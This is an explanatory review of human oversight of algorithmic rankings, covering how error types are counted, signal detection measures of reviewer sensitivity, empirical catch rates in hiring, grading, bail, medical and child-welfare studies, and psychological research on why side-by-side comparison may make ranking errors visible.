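# Human oversight of algorithmic rankings: how presentation format affects error detection

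## What is being checked, and how is a caught error counted?

In human oversight of an algorithmic ranking, a person checks an order that software has computed from scores and can change it before anyone acts on it. Employers use software to rank job applicants, police forces to rank photographs by their likeness to a suspect's face, and translation firms to rank candidate translations by estimated quality. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for such checks. He took oversight to mean a person's judgement about a particular output as it arrives, such as a judge's decision before a trial about whether to follow a risk score. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking that policymakers expect of them.

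Designers can change how options are presented to a reviewer without changing the algorithm. The reviewer may see options one at a time, side by side, or in groups of similar cases, and might miss a mistake in a case shown alone but notice it when a better case is shown alongside. Testing this requires carefully defining what an error is and what counts as catching one.

### From a score to a shortlist

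Suppose 200 people apply for a job as a payroll manager. The employer's software extracts features from each CV, such as qualifications, past job titles and years of experience, compares them with the job description and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Sorting the applicants by score produces the algorithmic ranking. The employer then cuts the ranking by number (the top five) or by threshold (everyone above 75), and the recruiter sees the resulting shortlist. Suppose the employer takes the top five, who scored 91, 88, 84, 79 and 77. The sixth applicant scored 76.

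Products like this are common enough that the European Commission includes one in *Employment*, a page of worked examples for the EU's AI Act. The tool turns CVs into scores, "top 5" rankings and labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can review or override the results, but the Commission still treats the scores and rankings as a primary input to the decision.

The human check comes after the list has been cut, so our recruiter reads five CVs and nobody reads the other 195. Sorting also hides the differences in score between applicants. Fifth and sixth place are one point apart, and that point determines whose CV is read. An override is a decision that departs from the software's recommendation, and it is a corrective override if the recommendation was wrong. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance.

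### Ways of showing the same applicants

The simplest display shows one CV with its score. The recruiter accepts or rejects the score and moves on to the next candidate. Psychologists call this separate evaluation, because she judges each option with no other in view. In joint evaluation, she sees two or more at once.

A pair is the smallest case of joint evaluation. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) used pairs in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants appeared in two columns, with a row for each of six characteristics (gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score). Two thirds of the professionals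 also saw plus and minus grades from an AI, one for each characteristic and one overall. These professionals were as likely to follow an AI that used gender and nationality as one that ignored both. Since everyone in the experiment saw pairs, it does not show whether the same people would have done better or worse with one applicant at a time.

A larger comparison set might put all five shortlisted CVs on one screen. A full ranked list shows everyone in order, usually as rows with a name, a few facts and a score, so the recruiter sees each person's rank alongside their merits. A homogeneous group contains people who are alike in some stated respect, such as all the applicants with five to seven years in payroll, all those the software labelled "low fit", or all the women. Its members can appear together on a screen or one after another as a batch.

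A controlled test of any of these formats changes only the display and keeps the applicants, the errors and the reviewing time the same. This is difficult because showing two CVs instead of one doubles the information on the screen, and if reviewers also take longer, the extra time could explain why they catch more errors.

### Three ways for a ranking to be wrong

A misordering error puts a worse applicant above a better one. For example, the applicant ranked second might have run a payroll for two years, while the applicant ranked fourth has run a larger one for nine. The fourth applicant's CV calls the work "wages administration", and the software fails to match that phrase with the job description. A recruiter who compares the two CVs side by side has a fair chance of finding this error.

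A level error is an error in the score itself, whether or not the ranking is correct. Suppose the job requires a professional certificate, the software ignores this requirement, and none of the five candidates has one. All five should score in the fifties, but their order may still be correct. The harm depends on how the employer decides whom to interview. If the employer interviews the top five, the error doesn't change who is invited, and the recruiter misses only the warning that she should advertise again. If the employer uses a threshold of 75, the error gives interviews to people who should not get them. Comparing the five candidates with one another does little to reveal the error, because all their scores are too high for the same reason.

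An omission error keeps a good applicant out of the recruiter's sight. For example, an applicant formats her CV in two columns, and the software jumbles the lines and ranks her 140th. Rearranging the top five on the screen won't show her to the recruiter, who would have to look below the cut to find her. The Commission's page gives a more extreme example, in which employers use background-check software to exclude "high risk" applicants before a caseworker opens the file.

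The categories overlap. Scoring one applicant too high is a level error, and it also becomes a misordering error once it lifts him past a better rival. If the rival then falls from fifth place to sixth, there is an omission error too. So when a study reports what percentage of errors reviewers caught, it matters a good deal which errors the researchers planted or found.

Counting errors requires a right answer, which recruiters rarely have because they never learn how the people they rejected would have done. Experimenters can create one. Gaudeul and colleagues first asked 528 people to add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, then used them as the applicants. The professionals who later "hired" them earned money for every sum their chosen applicant had got right, so the better hire was the one with more correct sums. In field studies, researchers must rely on expert ratings, later job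 performance or errors they planted themselves, all of which can be disputed.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Noticing an error and correcting it are separate steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly divides the work into monitoring and intervention. A recruiter may notice that the applicant in second place is ranked too high, but then promote the wrong person or leave the list unchanged. A count of overrides therefore measures both steps together.

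Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from noise, to measure how well reviewers notice errors. The signal here is a wrong recommendation. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer flags. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the same scheme in a commercial test they are developing for people who work with AI. A candidate scores a hit by correcting an error in a draft and a false alarm by changing a true statement.

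The theory rests on a simple picture. Every recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. For right recommendations these impressions form a bell curve around a low average, for wrong ones they form a bell curve around a higher average, and the two curves overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds her personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

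d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

The function Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer who flags right and wrong recommendations equally often has a d′ of zero. The criterion c measures the reviewer's threshold for objecting and equals minus one half of the sum of the Z values of those two flagging rates. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when the reviewer objects readily.

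Take 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and two reviewers who check them all.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Right recommendations flagged (of 80) | 8 | 40 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 50% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Criterion c | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Correct calls out of 100 | 84 | 56 |

Reviewer B catches more errors than A but is worse at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. B flags half of all the recommendations, and so catches many of the real errors. If A lowered her threshold for objecting until she too caught 16 of the 20 errors, the model predicts that she would wrongly flag about 20 right recommendations, half as many as B. At A's current threshold, an employer might still prefer B. B misses four fewer errors but raises 32 more false alarms, which is a good trade if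 a missed error does more than eight times the harm of a false alarm.

People look first at overall accuracy, the last row of the table, but it is misleading. A reviewer who approves everything without opening a file makes 80 correct calls out of 100, only four fewer than A. Another who flags ten wrong recommendations and ten right ones also makes 80, despite finding half the errors. Accuracy also depends heavily on how common errors are. If a better algorithm made only 2 wrong recommendations in 100, and A's skill and threshold stayed the same, she would make about 89 correct calls, while the reviewer who approves everything would make 98.

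Accuracy can also stay the same while the pattern of mistakes changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help that the researchers generated with GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′, a measure of how well people tell theme from no theme, differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare the theme present. Their decision threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation showed no significant shift. Benk and Miller varied the kind of help rather than the number of options shown, and they counted a hit when someone found a real theme, not when someone caught an AI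 error, so their result is more a warning about measurement than evidence on formats.

A hit rate alone can also mislead. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When an AI contradicted a person's first answer, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. The high hit rate therefore came mostly from people sticking to their first answers. Those two rates give a d′ of about 0.4 for the cases of disagreement. The errors were the AI's own, but the analysis did not compare presentation formats.

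Sensitivity also has weaknesses. It assumes, for convenience, two bell curves of equal width. The formula fails for a reviewer who raises no false alarms, because Z(0) is minus infinity, and Peh and colleagues include a correction for such cases. Sensitivity is also imprecise when counts are small. With 20 errors to find, a hit rate of 60% is uncertain by roughly 21 percentage points either way.

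Errors are also hard to compare across formats because the display changes what a reviewer can flag. A reviewer who sees one applicant can flag a wrong score, while one who sees two can flag a wrong order. In a list of five, ranking first an applicant who should be last puts four of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Percentages correct are not directly comparable either. If a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 knows that exactly one of two recommendations is wrong and has to pick it, the standard signal detection model predicts that she will succeed about 86% of the time. If she judges recommendations singly, with half of them wrong and a neutral threshold, it predicts that she will be correct about 77% of the time. Her sensitivity is the same in both cases, but the pair lets her compare two impressions. Researchers who report only percentages can mistake this difference for an improvement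 in the reviewer.

### What Article 14 requires

Human oversight of hiring software is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act classes systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Under the Act's current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 does not set a minimum hit rate or specify a presentation format.

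These duties do not apply to hiring systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show compliance. Standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). For now, providers have to decide for themselves what interface is appropriate for checking a ranking.

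## How many errors do reviewers catch when cases come one at a time?

People who check an algorithm's output one case at a time correct roughly half of its errors, and often fewer. The figures below range from about 20% to about 60%, depending on the task and what the reviewers know. None of the researchers compared separate and joint evaluation, so their results give a baseline for other formats but cannot show that people missed errors because they saw each case alone. Nearly all the errors were level errors, because a single case cannot be put in the wrong order.

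### A three-point error in a school grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a very easy checking task. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was three points too low. For the rest, only one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was three points too high.

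The researchers also randomized whether teachers were told that the grade came from a colleague or an AI grader. In fact, the researchers had chosen it themselves, after using ChatGPT-4o to check that AI graders make this kind of mistake. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

The researchers measured the distance between each teacher's final grade and the fair one. This distance would average 3 points if every teacher accepted the proposed grade and 0 if every teacher corrected it fully. When the proposed grade was too low, the average distance was 1.38 points if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the AI label added 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average distance under the colleague label. When the proposed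 grade was too high, the average distance was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Teachers thus corrected unfairly low grades by less when they believed an AI had given them. The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is broader than these results support, because the AI label made no detectable difference to generous grades. Teachers left about 1.4 points of error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, and the AI label added only 0.3 points.

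We can't tell from the average distance how many teachers caught the error. A figure of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers changed nothing, or that all of them moved halfway. Some teachers may also have seen the error and chosen to correct it only partly. Several commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when grading, which might explain why a student who had earned a 2 often got more. The stakes were also low, since the student was invented and the reward for finishing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity.

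### Catch rates over many cases

Measuring hit rates and false alarm rates requires more than one judgement per person. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, provides both rates. Researchers planted errors among the system's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so they distinguished errors from correct outputs fairly well but were reluctant to disagree. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives. After seeing the AI's output, they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the others.

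The largest study used errors that AI models had made on their own. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The 3,957 questions resembled AI oversight work, such as deciding whether a robot's plan is dangerous or whether a chatbot is lying, and raters answered them one at a time. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the AI model Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked through smaller subtasks, many of which Google's Gemini had already filled in. The researchers then combined three raters' answers into a committee verdict.

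On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw Sonnet's candidates. On Gemini's errors, committees' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they saw Gemini's candidates. Overall accuracy changed little (62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's) because both kinds of help made raters more accurate on the questions that the models got right.

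The 36.7% is the share of the model's errors that the unaided raters' own answers would have corrected. Those raters never saw the model's answer, so this figure is not quite a catch rate either. Shi and colleagues also ran the three conditions as separate studies and could not establish that raters were assigned to them at random. If the unaided raters were unusually good, that would exaggerate both falls, because both are measured against that group.

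Raters often missed Sonnet's errors even when the correct answer was also on the screen. In some cases, Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right. Among raters who picked one of the listed answers in these cases, only 11% chose the correct one on a test of spotting lies, and 16% on a test of which reply a person in a conversation had preferred. Random picks would have been right more often. Perhaps Sonnet's reasons were persuasive, or perhaps the questions that mislead a model tend to mislead people too.

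Doctors did somewhat better against a system that failed completely. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so each correct answer required overriding the AI, which the physicians must have done in at least about 58% of cases. The researchers had also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that block, which made the task itself harder, and 38% of the participants were still in training.

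Neely reports that only six of the physicians (12.5%) said unprompted that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. A reviewer can therefore correct many individual errors without realising that the tool has broken down, and an employer who counts only overrides would not learn of the breakdown from that reviewer.

### Too little effort, or too many overrides?

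Reviewers may miss errors because they don't look hard enough. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a simple model in which a recruiter makes the effort to check only if the AI's recommendation leaves enough doubt to justify it. If C is the effort of checking relative to the value of a correct decision, she checks only when the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal, lies between C and 1 − C.

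Suppose C is 0.2. She checks an AI that is right 75% of the time, because its 25% chance of error is above C, but she accepts the recommendations of an AI that is right 85% of the time, because its 15% chance of error is below C. If checking always reveals the truth, as the model assumes, she makes no mistakes with the worse AI and gets 15% of cases wrong with the better one. In the full model, the AI's confidence varies between candidates, so a better AI makes her check less often rather than stop checking. Improving the AI can still make the joint decisions worse.

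Dell’Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software job. They saw one application at a time and could invite as many applicants as they liked, unlike recruiters who fill a few places from a shortlist. Their only task was to judge whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Each judgment had a right answer because the applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's skills. Recruiters were randomly assigned no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and the instructions described the AI's accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

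Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application, about 30 seconds, compared with about 20 for those with no AI and slightly less for those with the 85% AI. They followed the AI's recommendation 53% of the time, compared with 74% for recruiters with the 85% AI. But the groups hardly differed in how often they clicked to open parts of an application, or in how often they decided correctly (72.3% with no AI, 74.4% with the 85% AI and 75.4% with the 75% AI). The difference in correct decisions between the two AI groups was well within chance (p of about 0.5). It came close to statistical significance (p of 0.05 to 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a good AI reduces the time people spend than that it makes their decisions worse.

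Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The better AI's recommendations would have been right 85% of the time if left unchanged, but the recruiters lowered that to 74%. In his view, the recruiters were too alert, and a firm with a simple prediction task like this should remove them from it. He also objected that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that their AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so this wording may have caused the difference in results. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication but is more hopeful that the difference in time will remain.

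A simple calculation supports his main point. If recruiters followed the better AI 74% of the time and were right 74% of the time, they must have overridden about 52% of its wrong recommendations and 22% of its right ones. In 100 applications, they would have corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors and wrongly overridden about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Their hit rate was typical of this section, but false alarms reduced their accuracy. These figures are rough, since the same calculation for the worse AI gives a hit rate of 95%, which is implausible for people who were right 72% of the time on their own.

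Low effort does not seem to be the whole problem. In the heart-sound trial, one group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, and Neely reports that this did not improve their performance. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. This seems to conflict with the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, in which people who had answered first mostly kept their answers when a wrong AI contradicted them. But keeping an answer helps only if it was right, and the physicians' first answers about heart sounds must often have been doubtful.

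### Deference to the label

Reviewers may also see the error but let it stand because of who, or what, made the recommendation. The Greek experiment tests this fairly cleanly, because the grade and the script were identical and only the label changed. After grading, the teachers rated the source of the grade on qualities such as ability and responsibility. For the harsh grade, perceived ability accounted statistically for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47% (the two overlap, so the percentages can't be added together). Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let a harsh AI grade stand when they see the AI as competent and accountable.

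That explanation is shaky because the same teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, whether the grade was harsh or generous, which is odd if they deferred to the AI for its ability. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The label's effect was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who felt confident with technology. It was close to zero in the corresponding comparison groups, though Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these contrasts may be noise.

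Reviewers may also follow a recommendation to avoid blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases that could have gone either way. This fits the idea that judges face less blame when a released defendant reoffends if they can point to the algorithm. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame may let through an error she has noticed, and a clearer display would do little to change her mind.

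### What did the successful reviewers know?

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many errors in a real, high-stakes job. For each report of possible neglect or abuse, a worker decides whether to send someone to investigate. From August 2016, the county's software showed the worker a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would later be removed from home or that someone would report the family again. The software flagged the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. For more than a year, a technical fault corrupted some inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Most displayed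 scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to study how workers responded to them.

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and seemed to discount them only at the top of the scale. They still investigated most of the cases that the software wrongly flagged as mandatory, declining 43% of them, compared with 34% of all flagged cases.

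The recalculated score is only an algorithm's estimate, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right. As a further check, we can look at what the social workers who visited the families decided. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for services in more than half of those where the displayed score had been too low, and in 15% of the others.

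Besides seeing the score, these reviewers had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which still contained the history that the software had counted as zero. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Access to the records may explain why scores that were too low were easier to catch. A worker who reads about an earlier removal from home has a specific reason to doubt a low score. To catch a score that is too high, the worker has to notice that the records contain no such facts. The software did not show the inputs behind the score. If it had, workers might have found the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

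Extra information does not help every reviewer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm used facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges to recommend release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, rejecting 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

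It is hard to tell which overrides were corrective, because a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date or commit a new offence outside. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would detain, so the researchers could use the outcomes of those releases. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead.

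On average, the judges' overrides raised this misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but they were only about six people, so the evidence on what sets them apart is suggestive.

The better judges worked from the same report as the others, usually before the hearing. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked alike on the recorded factors. But the report also held details that the algorithm ignored, such as the full description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and an officer's notes on signs of mental illness. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the better judges' decisions from the recorded factors alone. The judges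 outperformed it, which suggests that their advantage came from those other details. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the rest gave more to demographic facts such as race. Earlier, unrelated cases also influenced the weaker judges, even though cases came one at a time. They detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

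Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence. Two readings of the same X-ray are likely to share errors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The same is true for a recruiter who reads only the CV that the software has already scored. She adds most when she notices something the software missed, such as nine years of payroll work under the heading "wages administration".

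## Why might comparison make an error visible?

A recruiter who sees one applicant has to judge him against a standard in her head. If she sees two applicants side by side, she can also compare them with each other. Psychologists have offered three explanations for why this might make a mistake easier to see. They developed these explanations in experiments with shoppers, students and eyewitnesses, none of whom were checking an algorithm's work.

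### Numbers that mean little on their own

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 Chicago students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend $10 to $50. Some saw a like-new dictionary with 10,000 entries, some saw one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and some saw both. Students offered more for the smaller dictionary when they saw only one of the two, but more for the larger one when they saw both.

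Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but they do know that a torn cover is bad. He calls an attribute hard to evaluate if a person can't tell how good a value is without a comparison. When people evaluate options separately, they give such attributes little weight and rely on the ones they can judge. A second dictionary helps them judge the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

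Hsee found the same pattern with job candidates. Another 112 students said what salary they would pay a programmer who had to use a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 but had written only 10 KY programs, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The grades came from the students' own university, so they knew how good a 4.9 was. When Hsee asked, they confirmed that they had much less idea whether 70 programs was a lot. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average salaries.

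| | Average offer when seen alone | Average offer when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary, 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Programmer, grade average 4.9, 10 programs | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| Programmer, grade average 3.0, 70 programs | $26,800 | $33,200 |

In both experiments, the evidence for the reversal was strong (p < 0.001), but the evidence for one of the two preferences behind it was weak. The difference in dictionary prices in separate evaluation and the difference in salaries in joint evaluation each had p = 0.1.

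Knowing an attribute's range can give people a scale for judging it, even without a second option. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate one foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing else about the exam gave her an average of 5.1 if she had scored 1,100 and 5.8 if she had scored 1,400. Other students learned that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, and their average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. In another experiment, 202 students priced two CD players, one that held more discs and one with less sound distortion. Their preference reversed depending on whether they evaluated the players separately or together, but the reversal disappeared when students also knew the usual range of distortion.

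An employer might get some of the benefit of comparison by printing a range next to a single CV, such as "applicants for this job have 0 to 12 years in payroll". Evaluability also implies that an experienced recruiter will gain less than a novice from seeing two CVs, because the recruiter already knows the usual range.

A reversal shows that the display changed people's judgement, but not which judgement was right. Nobody can say what a torn dictionary is worth, or whether 70 KY programs make up for poor grades. Experiments in which one option is plainly better bear most directly on error. Hsee (1998) found that, among people who saw only one set of dinnerware, those shown 24 intact pieces valued their set more highly than those shown the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

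In *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles* (Bateman, Dent and colleagues, 2007), British students rated bets from 0 to 20. One bet offered 7 chances in 36 of winning £9 and otherwise paid nothing. A second was identical except that the loser had to pay 5 pence, which makes it strictly worse. Students who saw only one bet gave the first an average of 9.3 and the second 13.2, perhaps because £9 looks like a good prize next to a 5p loss. Another 44 students saw both bets and rated them 13.1 and 9.8, which is the correct order. This is close to a ranking error that people can see only when they evaluate the options together, although the error was the participants' own, not an algorithm's.

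### Differences along a shared dimension

Putting two options side by side makes some of their differences easier to see than others. Gentner and Markman (1994), in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, proposed that people compare two things by first matching up their parts. An alignable difference is a difference between matching parts, such as the difference in price between a hotel room and a motel room. A nonalignable difference is something about one item that has no counterpart in the other, such as the fact that you can read a magazine but not a kitten.

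If people find differences by matching the parts of two things, they should find them more easily between similar things, which have more parts to match. This is surprising because dissimilar things differ in more ways. Gentner and Markman tested the prediction by giving 32 students a sheet with 40 pairs of words, half of them similar and half dissimilar. The students had five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. On average, they listed a difference for 11.4 of the similar pairs and 5.9 of the dissimilar ones.

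Nearly all of the gap came from alignable differences, with 9.0 for similar pairs and 3.9 for dissimilar ones. The students listed about two nonalignable differences for each kind of pair. They might have found the similar pairs more appealing, so Gentner and Markman repeated the task with 48 students who each saw only one kind. These students still listed more differences for similar pairs (18.4) than for dissimilar ones (13.8), though the gap was smaller.

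One of the two payroll applicants described earlier has two years' experience and the other has nine. They can be compared directly on years of experience, so the recruiter should spot this difference quickly once she has understood that "wages administration" means payroll. If one of them also once uncovered a fraud by a supplier, and the other CV has nothing comparable, she may give that less thought. A table with a row for each characteristic, like the one Gaudeul and colleagues showed their professionals, makes it easy to line up the differences it includes but leaves out anything that has no row.

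A large enough difference can stand out even if it is nonalignable. *Clarifying the role of alignability in similarity comparisons* (Jameson, Gentner and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of an elephant that appears in only one of two scenes, while the alignable difference is a flea. A recruiter comparing two CVs would presumably notice a prison sentence for embezzlement in one, whatever the other contained.

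Gentner and Markman varied how similar the items were but always presented them in pairs, so they did not compare joint evaluation with separate evaluation. Their students also only had to name a difference, whereas someone checking a ranking has to decide whether the difference matters and whether the algorithm got the ranking wrong.

### Features that everyone shares

Police can show a witness a suspect's photograph alone (a "showup" in the US) or in a line-up, alongside photographs of several similar-looking people known to be innocent (the fillers). Wixted and Mickes (2014), in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, explain why witnesses might tell guilty suspects from innocent ones better in a line-up than in a showup.

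Suppose a witness saw a young white man with an oval face and small eyes rob a shop. The police look for young white men, so any suspect they arrest will be young and white, guilty or not. Only the face shape and eyes can help distinguish a guilty suspect from an innocent one. A witness who sees one photograph may find the man familiar partly because he is young and white. Seeing six young white men together lets the witness tell at once that age and race are no help, and concentrate on face shape and eyes.

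Wixted and Mickes put illustrative numbers on this. Each feature gives the witness a feeling of familiarity. If the witness saw the feature at the crime, the feeling has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1.56 across suspects. If the feature is new to the witness, it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The witness adds up the features. A measure called dₐ, a version of d′ for bell curves of unequal width, then describes how well the total separates guilty from innocent suspects:

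dₐ = (mean for guilty − mean for innocent) / √(average of the two variances)

With all four features, the guilty total has a mean of 4 and a variance of 6.24, and the innocent total has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5.12, so dₐ is 0.84. If the witness ignores age and race, the means fall to 2 and 0 and the variances to 3.12 and 2. These shared features add noise without changing the difference between the means, so ignoring them raises dₐ to 1.25.

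Suppose software shortlists five applicants because their CVs contain phrases such as "payroll" and "month-end close". A recruiter who reads one CV alone may be impressed by the phrases that put it on the list. If she sees all five, she can tell that these phrases do not distinguish the applicants and look for something that does. But if none of the five has a certificate the job requires, a recruiter who has learned to ignore what the CVs have in common may overlook that too.

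The evidence from line-ups is fairly good, though not all of it favours this explanation over others. Wixted and Mickes cite an average over 15 comparisons in which witnesses identified the guilty suspect 43% of the time from line-ups and 41% from showups, and the innocent suspect 11% of the time from line-ups and 18% from showups. Part of that advantage may not come from better discrimination. Colloff and Wixted explain in *Why are lineups better than showups?* that a mistaken witness can pick a filler from a line-up, which prevents some wrong identifications of an innocent suspect.

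Sequential line-ups, in which witnesses see the faces one at a time, provide a better test. If witnesses learn which features the faces share as they go along, they should do better when the suspect comes late. Gronlund and colleagues found this in an experiment that Wixted and Mickes describe. Witnesses did about as well as with a showup when the suspect came second, and about as well as with a simultaneous line-up when the suspect came fifth. A recruiter who reads five CVs in a row might therefore learn what they share without seeing two at once, but too late to help her judge the first.

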